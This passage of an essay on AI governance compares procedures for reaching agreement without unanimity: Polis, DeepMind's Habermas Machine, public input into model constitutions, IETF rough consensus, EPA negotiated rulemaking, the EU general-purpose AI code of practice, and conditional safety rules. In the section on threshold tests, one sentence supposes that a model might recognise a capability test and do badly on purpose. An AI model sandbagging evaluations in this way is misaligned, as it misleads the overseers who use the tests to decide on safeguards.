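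The formula also gives a group of 20 people as much influence as a group of 80, so a small group that votes together can nearly veto a statement. If all 80 people in the larger group had supported the licence and all 20 in the smaller one had opposed it, the score would have been only 0.04. A statement with only one vote in each group, both in favour, scores 0.44, the same as incident reporting, so organisers should ignore statements that few people have seen.

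In 2015, Taiwan used Polis in the dispute over whether Uber could operate there. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on matters such as insurance and fair competition, and the government used these points in new rules for taxis that customers book through apps. It could do this even though the participants had not settled whether Uber was good for Taiwan.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can find an acceptable statement only if somebody has written it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write such statements and described the model in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions.

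Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The Habermas Machine drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and runs a simulated election using a voting method designed to handle the cycles described earlier. The members then rank the leading statements and criticise the winner. The machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the group chooses a final statement.

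The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, 439 people from the United Kingdom compared the machine's statements with those of a participant who had acted as the group's mediator. They preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)* notes that the final versions still represented minority views. The machine gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than their numbers alone would justify. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, which would mean about four people changing sides on a question that had split 100 people evenly.

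The team then repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population and got similar results. The same researchers ran both, so this is weaker support than an independent replication.

The 56 to 44 preference for the machine is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The machine's advantage may be mostly that it can serve thousands of groups at once, which trained mediators cannot do. Tessler has acknowledged that it does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. If everyone in a group believes something false about AI, the machine will include that belief in what it writes without correcting it.

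Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, worries that people who write to a machine may not develop sympathy for the other side, because they get no chance to explain their feelings to one another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* also argues that members of an assembly form bonds and take responsibility for their proposals together, whereas a judgement that AI puts together has no actual group behind it. A politician can ignore a text more easily than 40 people who will tell a newspaper that she ignored them. However, the paper suggests that AI may depend less on organisers who choose the experts and set the agenda.

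Someone has to train and run the AI used for deliberation, and the company that built the Habermas Machine is also a frontier developer. If a government used such a system to find out what people thought about licensing frontier developers, it would need a way to check that the system had summarised their views fairly. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

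### What has public input changed in AI models?

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution", a set of principles that its staff originally wrote. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see what the public would write instead. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on them (Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* also describes the project). Anthropic then created a public constitution from the statements that had enough support in every group.

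About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

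The method excluded some of the most interesting statements from the constitution because participants disagreed about them. One such disagreement was over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights. Leaving this question out is reasonable for a document meant to express shared principles. But the model will still have to respond when a user asks about such a conflict, and the people who train it will decide how.

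The project was an experiment, and Anthropic did not use the public's constitution in its products. In March 2024, however, it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, again written mainly by its own staff.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and later set up a small team to build on their work. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Spec and postponed or rejected other changes. This exercise has a more direct effect on products than the Anthropic experiment,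 but it is closer to a survey than to deliberation because the participants did not talk to one another.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations in which participants answer survey questions and can respond to one another's views. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, of whom 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisers say the Dialogues are not a nationally representative poll, so this figure does not measure world opinion. In a consultation on AI agents, people preferred agents that ask permission, even if they are slower, and 94 percent of those who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it makes an error (Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*). The organisation's *Frontier AI Agents with collective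 input* connects one round to Stanford's industry-wide forum. The influence of the Dialogues is harder to trace than that of the Anthropic project, which can be seen in a particular principle.

| Project | Participants | Known effect on a model or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model; one principle in Claude 3's constitution |
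| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | A team inside OpenAI, but no specific rule |
| OpenAI's Model Spec consultation, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in various countries | Changes to some passages |
| Global Dialogues, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Advice to developers and policymakers, but no specific rule |

*Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, compares deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the projects described here, the company kept the final decision. It would be strange for a company to bind itself to whatever 1,000 strangers preferred, and some of their preferences might be unsafe or illegal. But a company that can reject any result also risks little by consulting the public.

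### Consultation for show

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) place most participatory AI projects on the rungs where authorities inform or consult people but keep the decision for themselves. They also studied AI policy in North Carolina and warn of "legitimacy before protection": a state can win trust by publishing plans and lists of its AI systems before anyone has a right to challenge those systems' decisions. A well-publicised assembly could also win trust before people have that right.

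Companies' ordinary practice gives some grounds for suspicion. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents that recommend involving the people AI affects, for reasons such as sharing power and anticipating risks. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, interviewed ten, and found that companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law. Most of the 130 came from an online pool of paid research participants, so the survey may not reflect practice at frontier developers.

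In May 2026 Governor Newsom invited every California resident to take part in a consultation on AI through Engaged California, an online programme. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes as holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. An open invitation is fairer than choosing participants by lottery in that nobody is turned away, but it attracts people who already have strong views, and an organised group can tell its members to join. The governor's office says the results will help guide policy, but Newsom leaves office in January and his successor has made no such promise.

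A sponsor can make a consultation more than symbolic by saying in advance which decisions are open and by responding publicly to each recommendation with reasons. The sponsor still makes the final decision, but ignoring the results becomes more embarrassing.

### Who is missing from the room?

By design, companies, unions and campaign groups usually take part in an assembly only as witnesses, if at all. A member chosen by lottery has no donors to please and no election to win, and lobbyists have only a few weeks to reach her. She can also change her mind without betraying anybody, which is difficult for a union negotiator. In the example of the licence that delays a cancer cure but reduces the risk of disaster, an assembly could hear from patients and safety researchers and then say how much delay it would accept, a question most polls don't ask.

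Organised groups can still block a decision they had no part in. If an assembly recommended a licence, developers could lobby the legislature against it, as they did with SB 1047, and by then the assembly would have disbanded. Its recommendation might give politicians some cover, but not votes or campaign money.

In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore made the most ambitious proposal of this kind. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both frontier labs and governments could slow AI's development. Its independence would address the complaint that sponsors choose the question. It might also make the assembly acceptable to the companies, since several say they want pacing but each dislikes the referee another has proposed.

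Independence from governments would leave the assembly without power to enforce its decision. The Global Assembly of 2021 is a partial precedent. In it, 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed climate change and presented a declaration at the UN's climate summit in Glasgow. Governments were free to ignore the declaration. An administration that rejects "global governance" of AI by other governments is unlikely to accept it from 100 people chosen by lottery, and China would have to let its citizens take part freely. A global assembly on AI would probably have to rely on persuasion at first, unless frontier developers agreed beforehand to follow its decision on some limited question, such as how long to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

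## How can organised parties settle rules without full agreement?

A citizens' assembly usually excludes companies, unions and governments, which can then block its recommendations. Other procedures include these parties and are designed to produce a rule they will follow even if some of them still dislike it. Internet engineers use one of the oldest of these procedures.

### Answering objections instead of counting votes

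The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal members and decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains this method.

The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. The group examines each objection and may change the proposal, persuade the objector, or decide that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. In that last case, the chair can declare rough consensus while the objector still disagrees, but she has to give reasons, and the objector can appeal.

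Numbers therefore matter less than arguments. If 100 engineers support a standard but nobody answers five who say it will congest the network, there is no consensus. In Resnick's reverse case, an objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat an objection that a few experts have already answered. If the recruits have nothing to add, the experts prevail. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea, partly because nobody can count hums precisely.

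This protects a group from both a stubborn individual and a meeting packed with one side's supporters. It could improve talks about a licence for training large AI models. If five open-weight developers pointed out that they cannot monitor a model after people download it, the other delegates would have to change the licence or explain why it was worth having anyway, and could not just outvote them.

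But an engineer can often show that an objection is wrong by running code, whereas a chair could not show this way that someone was wrong to reject a one-point rise in the risk of disaster. IETF standards are also voluntary, so a company that loses an argument can ignore the result. Resnick complains that even among engineers, rough consensus has drifted towards voting. He also condemns deals in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because both flaws remain, but diplomats depend on such deals, as the Bonn summit of 1978 showed.

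ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, handles more political questions, and its record is mixed. Its greatest success was a plan to replace the American government's oversight of the system, which companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups took about two years to agree on. The American government then let its contract with ICANN expire in October 2016. It had said at the start that it would not hand its role to another government or an intergovernmental body, and it could have kept the contract if the talks had failed.

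Other disputes lasted much longer. Privacy advocates argued with trademark owners and police for over a decade about whether ICANN should publish the names and addresses of website owners. ICANN's board imposed temporary limits on publication in May 2018, days before a new EU privacy law took effect. Amazon applied for the domain ending ".amazon" in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the Amazon region. The company got the domain eight years later, still without their agreement.

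### Does negotiating a rule save time or lawsuits?

An American agency normally publishes a draft regulation, invites comments and then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee of companies, campaign groups and officials first tries to agree on the draft. The lawyer Philip Harter proposed a detailed design for this process in 1982. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), every participant would have to consent to the result, unless they agreed otherwise. But the agency's negotiator could explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. A company considering a veto would then have to compare the committee's draft with the agency's likely rule, rather than with no rule.

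Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and Congress endorsed the method in 1990. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested both promises, mainly on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the method most.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 2.8 years for 12 rules | 3.0 years for substantial EPA rules begun in 1986–1989 |
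| The same, counting three unfinished rules | At least 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Share that someone challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 35% of significant rules under two major laws; 26% of all EPA rules |

Officials had claimed that negotiation cut the share of EPA rules facing a lawsuit from 80 percent to 20 percent. Coglianese traced the 80 percent figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. The 20 percent figure came from an incomplete count.

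Twelve rules are a small sample. If negotiated rules faced lawsuits at the ordinary rate of 35 percent, chance would produce six or more challenges about one time in five. The study is therefore weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits. It is better evidence against the official claim, since a true rate of 20 percent would produce six or more challenges only about one time in 50.

Some of the lawsuits came from participants in the negotiations and others from outsiders. An asbestos industry association signed a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools and then challenged the rule. Several oil companies sued over a rule on cleaner petrol, even though commentators praised it as a model of negotiation and one report called the agreement "nearly litigation-proof". An association of tanker-truck firms, which had no representative on the committee, also sued. The rule would have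 held its members liable for substandard fuel that they carried for refiners.

Harter replied that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly, ignored differences between lawsuits and overlooked negotiation's main benefit, better rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected all three points and said there was no credible evidence that the rules were better. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, think nobody has thoroughly refuted Coglianese's original findings, though they note the small samples. They also raise the possibility that agencies negotiated the rules most likely to cause trouble, whereas Coglianese had argued that the EPA mostly chose less important rules to negotiate.

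People who helped negotiate EPA rules liked the process. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report interviews with participants in negotiated and ordinary EPA rulemaking. Those who had negotiated said they learned more and rated the rules more highly, whether they came from business, government or environmental groups. They were more satisfied even after the researchers allowed for how much each rule benefited them. However, negotiation cost participants nearly twice as much as ordinary rulemaking, relative to their means, and smaller groups felt this most.

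Coglianese objects that a rule can satisfy the participants without satisfying the public. A committee of AI developers and safety groups might be delighted with a rule that did nothing for a translator who is losing her clients. The choice of participants is therefore very important. Their satisfaction still has some value, because people who accept a rule may follow it more willingly.

American agencies have mostly lost interest in negotiating rules with the affected parties. They set up 63 committees to do this from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 announcements of such talks in the next five and a half years, and Congress had required 11 of them. They conclude that negotiation works best when an agency can easily identify a moderate number of parties with definite, conflicting interests. Talks about four dams in Maine met these conditions, but talks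 about national school standards did not. The method might suit a rule on how long a company must wait before using a new AI model to build the next one, since the rule would directly affect only a few companies. It might not suit a rule on AI in the workplace, which would affect nearly everyone.

### A thousand participants in Brussels

The EU tried something much larger when it drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act of 2024 gives developers of general-purpose models duties but leaves many of those duties vague, partly because legislators added the subject late, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025 and allowed the European Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready by August or was inadequate.

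The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of severe risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Participants commented on each draft, usually within two to four weeks, but none had a veto, and the experts decided what to change.

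| Date | Text | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | An outline; its six severe risks included large-scale discrimination |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | More detailed commitments |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Four compulsory risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

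The final code partly reversed the third draft's change. Discrimination stayed off the compulsory list, but companies must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other severe risks. Copyright holders fared worse, because the final code dropped the third draft's request that companies seek information about protected material in datasets that others had collected.

Nearly everyone complained about the code at some point. In March 2025 members of the European Parliament wrote that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had passed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Meta, by contrast, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the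 EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

The most serious complaint was about access. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model developers attended special workshops with the experts leading the working groups, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The European Writers' Council supported the complaint from its own experience as a participant in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in June the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to help. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged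 access as the drafting ended.

Some of the inequality was deliberate, since the AI Act gives model developers the leading role and other groups a supporting one. A voluntary code also achieves little if no developer signs it, and the drafters needed to learn from developers about their models. But a meeting to explain how a safety test works can easily become a meeting about whether to require it, and only the developers were there. Formally opening the process to other groups did not make up for this, because a writers' association with two employees cannot answer a long technical draft in two weeks as well as Google can. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

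The access's effect on the text is harder to judge. Companies wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks and got one, but the experts may also have thought the evidence was stronger for the risks that stayed on it. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories to the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that do not sign must prove their compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted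 only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The companies that have disappeared from the list since 2025 are small. The absence of Meta and the leading Chinese developers matters more, but refusing to sign does not free a company from the Act. This is the code's main advantage over the White House accord of September 2026, which is not backed by law. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether signatories keep their promises or whether companies that did not sign face consequences.

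### When a participant leaves

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices together with researchers and civil society. Participation was entirely voluntary, and Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. The Partnership had also not endorsed the bans on some uses of facial recognition that Access Now was campaigning for.

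A campaign group gives a body like this its time and some of its reputation in return for a chance to influence companies. If it gains no influence, the group may do better by lobbying legislators, and staying on as a member may help companies look more accountable than they are. Companies make similar calculations. Baidu, the Partnership's first Chinese member, also left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost of membership and tension between the United States and China.

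A resignation can make agreement easier without resolving the disagreement. If the strongest critic of facial recognition leaves, the remaining members may quickly agree on guidelines for using it. Readers who see only the list of members who approved the guidelines would not know about the critic. Publishing resignations and dissenting opinions with the final text would help readers see who objected and why.

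### The same rule for different reasons

Members of a group can accept a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorised agreement" in 1995. People can pass a law protecting endangered species even if some think nature has value in itself, some want to keep ecosystems stable, and others think a rare plant might yield a medicine. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described something similar in the human rights debates of the 1940s, when people with opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

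Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. They argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term risks could work together on policies both wanted, even if neither persuaded the other. Incident reporting is a good candidate, because the same law can win support from a safety researcher who wants early signs that people are losing control of AI, a consumer group that wants evidence for lawsuits, and a minister who wants warning of cyberattacks.

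The parties' reasons for supporting a rule will matter when somebody has to interpret it. If a law requires companies to report AI incidents and a hiring system rejects thousands of older applicants, a consumer group will want that reported, while a safety researcher may fear that such reports will bury the ones about loss of control. Drafters can avoid some of these disputes by listing examples in the law, but a new kind of AI may not resemble any of them.

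Sunstein distinguished such agreements from the opposite case, where people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Most of the points of convergence from the UN Dialogue in Geneva are shared principles of this sort. Governments that agree on human rights "throughout the life of an AI system" may still disagree about what this requires of every actual system. For a regulator, an agreed rule is usually more useful than a principle whose application is disputed, even if the parties disagree about the reasons for the rule.

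In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could remain stable and just when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens accept the same basic principles of justice, each for moral reasons found in their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other because neither could win, but either side might have ended the toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the principles even when they gain the power to break them.

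This gives a test for companies that support pacing. A developer that favours a speed limit while it is behind, but would oppose the same limit after taking the lead, has accepted only a truce. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a single democratic society, though. Companies or rival states can't be expected to share principles of justice before they agree on a testing rule, so a truce that lasts five years may still be worth having.

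Sometimes the best available agreement is among a few willing parties. In September 1987, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later created a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member state joined. A small group of countries with frontier developers and advanced chips might likewise agree on safety tests, then offer chips or models to governments that adopted the tests.

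The ozone case was easier in one important way, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for what they stopped making, whereas nobody can yet sell a substitute for the most capable AI model. Small agreements can also multiply until companies do not know which to follow. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) already see this problem in AI rules in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. The parties most willing to sign may also be the ones that least need to. For example, countries that train no frontier models could easily agree on safe training, but their agreement would have little effect.

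### Rules that wait for evidence

Parties that disagree about the future can agree on a rule that takes effect only if a particular event happens. Suppose campaigners want a company to adopt safeguards costing $100 million in case its models learn to attack a power grid without human help. The company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its models will gain this ability in the next few years. Its critics put the chance at 60 percent. Both sides think that if they take the dispute to the legislature, the critics have a 30 percent chance of winning a law that requires the safeguards immediately.

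The company therefore expects the fight to cost it 30. It will not accept the safeguards now, at a cost of 100, or even a compromise that costs 50. But suppose the critics offer to end their campaign if the company promises to adopt the safeguards once a model crosses the threshold. The company expects this promise to cost 5 percent of 100, or 5, so it agrees. The critics agree too, because they think they will probably get the safeguards, and would have them whenever they were needed.

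The two sides can make this deal because they disagree about how likely the danger is. If the company shared its critics' forecast, it would expect to lose 60 by making the promise and would prefer to fight. Its response to the offer is also evidence of whether it believes what it says. If it calls the danger remote but refuses a rule that would bind it only if the danger arose, it may privately think the danger is greater, or it may not trust the test that would trigger the rule.

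That distrust can be reasonable, and it can undo the deal. Suppose the company runs the test itself, and the critics think it would detect a dangerous model only one time in four. The promise then gives them a 25 percent chance of having the safeguards when they are needed. They expect a 30 percent chance from the legislature, so they go back to campaigning.

Now suppose the critics choose the tester instead, and the company fears a 30 percent chance of a false alarm about a harmless model. It must add this to the 5 percent chance that the model really is dangerous:

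0.05 + (0.95 × 0.30) = 0.335

The company's expected loss rises from 5 to 33.5, so it also prefers the fight, though neither side has changed its forecast of what AI will do. In this example, both sides accept the deal only if the critics think the test catches more than 30 percent of dangerous models and the company thinks it wrongly flags fewer than about 26 percent of safe ones.

To set a real threshold, the parties have to decide which tasks the model must complete, how often it must succeed, what tools the testers may give it, and how hard they must try to bring out its abilities. A company might stop training just short of the threshold, or a model might recognise the test and do badly on purpose. The parties also have to decide whether the safeguards apply during a dispute. If they do, the company has a reason to cooperate quickly; otherwise it has a reason to delay, since it may be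 making money from the model in the meantime.

The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI shows how settling a rule without full agreement can go wrong. The companies changed the test for AGI and eventually dropped it. Anthropic handled an uncertain threshold better in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. This worked because Anthropic had written the policy, ran the tests and was willing to pay for the protections. A company that opposed the rule might have argued for months that the tests were inconclusive.

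A promise can also depend on what other parties do. In 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and similar products, provided that countries with about 90 percent of world trade in those products had joined by the following April. The original 29 fell short of that share, but others joined in time. AI companies could similarly promise to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, starting only when every company near the frontier had made the promise. A company that would slow down if its rivals did could then sign without the risk of slowing down alone. In the United States, the companies would probably need the government to organise this because of antitrust law. Outsiders would still have to check that every company was waiting.

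### Does seeking consensus protect the status quo?

In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects the power of those who shaped it. Presenting a consensus as the reasonable view that everyone shares hides the exclusion and the power behind it, and makes those who lost look unreasonable. She wants opponents to treat one another as legitimate adversaries and keep their disagreement public. On this view, a union that wants to stop an employer using AI should say so rather than join a working group on "responsible adoption", where the decision to use AI has already been made.

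Defenders of majority rule have a more formal objection to consensus. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions: it always gives a result, possibly a tie; it treats all voters alike; it treats both options alike; and if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins. A consensus rule doesn't treat both options alike, because among ten parties, one is enough to keep things as they are but all ten must agree to change them. One party can therefore block a new licence that the other nine want.

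May's theorem does not show that both options deserve equal treatment. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a reason to require broader agreement. If a decision needs only a few people's consent, those few can seriously harm everyone else. Requiring more people's consent reduces this danger, but bargaining takes longer and people can hold out for favours. They thought a group should choose the rule that minimises the combined harm and difficulty of bargaining, and that this would often not be a simple majority. Broad consent is worth more when a decision could ruin somebody or cannot be reversed.

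With frontier AI, that argument supports caution on both sides. A company might say that a majority should not be able to destroy its business without very good reason. Its critics could reply that the company is imposing a risk on everyone without asking for consent. A rule that requires consensus before the government may restrict training, but not before a company may train, protects only the company.

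How much consent a rule needs also depends on who can enforce it. A legislature can enforce rules on a company without its agreement, and waiting for that agreement would give the company a veto over its own regulation. But other countries cannot force the United States or China to obey, even as a majority, so an agreement on AI between the two needs the consent of both, however unfair that is to everyone else.

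Changing what happens when parties fail to agree can reduce the advantage that consensus gives to existing arrangements. Suppose a legislature decided by majority that a strict licence would take effect in a year unless developers, unions and safety groups all agreed on something better. The developers would then have a reason to compromise, though the safety groups could refuse every offer and get the licence they wanted. Requiring consensus would still favour one side, but an elected majority would have chosen which side.

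The threat of imposed rules pushes parties to agree only if they believe it will be carried out. The European Commission could have written common rules itself if the code of practice had failed, which gave companies a reason to help finish the code. But now that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, a company facing a similar deadline may find it easier to lobby for a delay than to negotiate.
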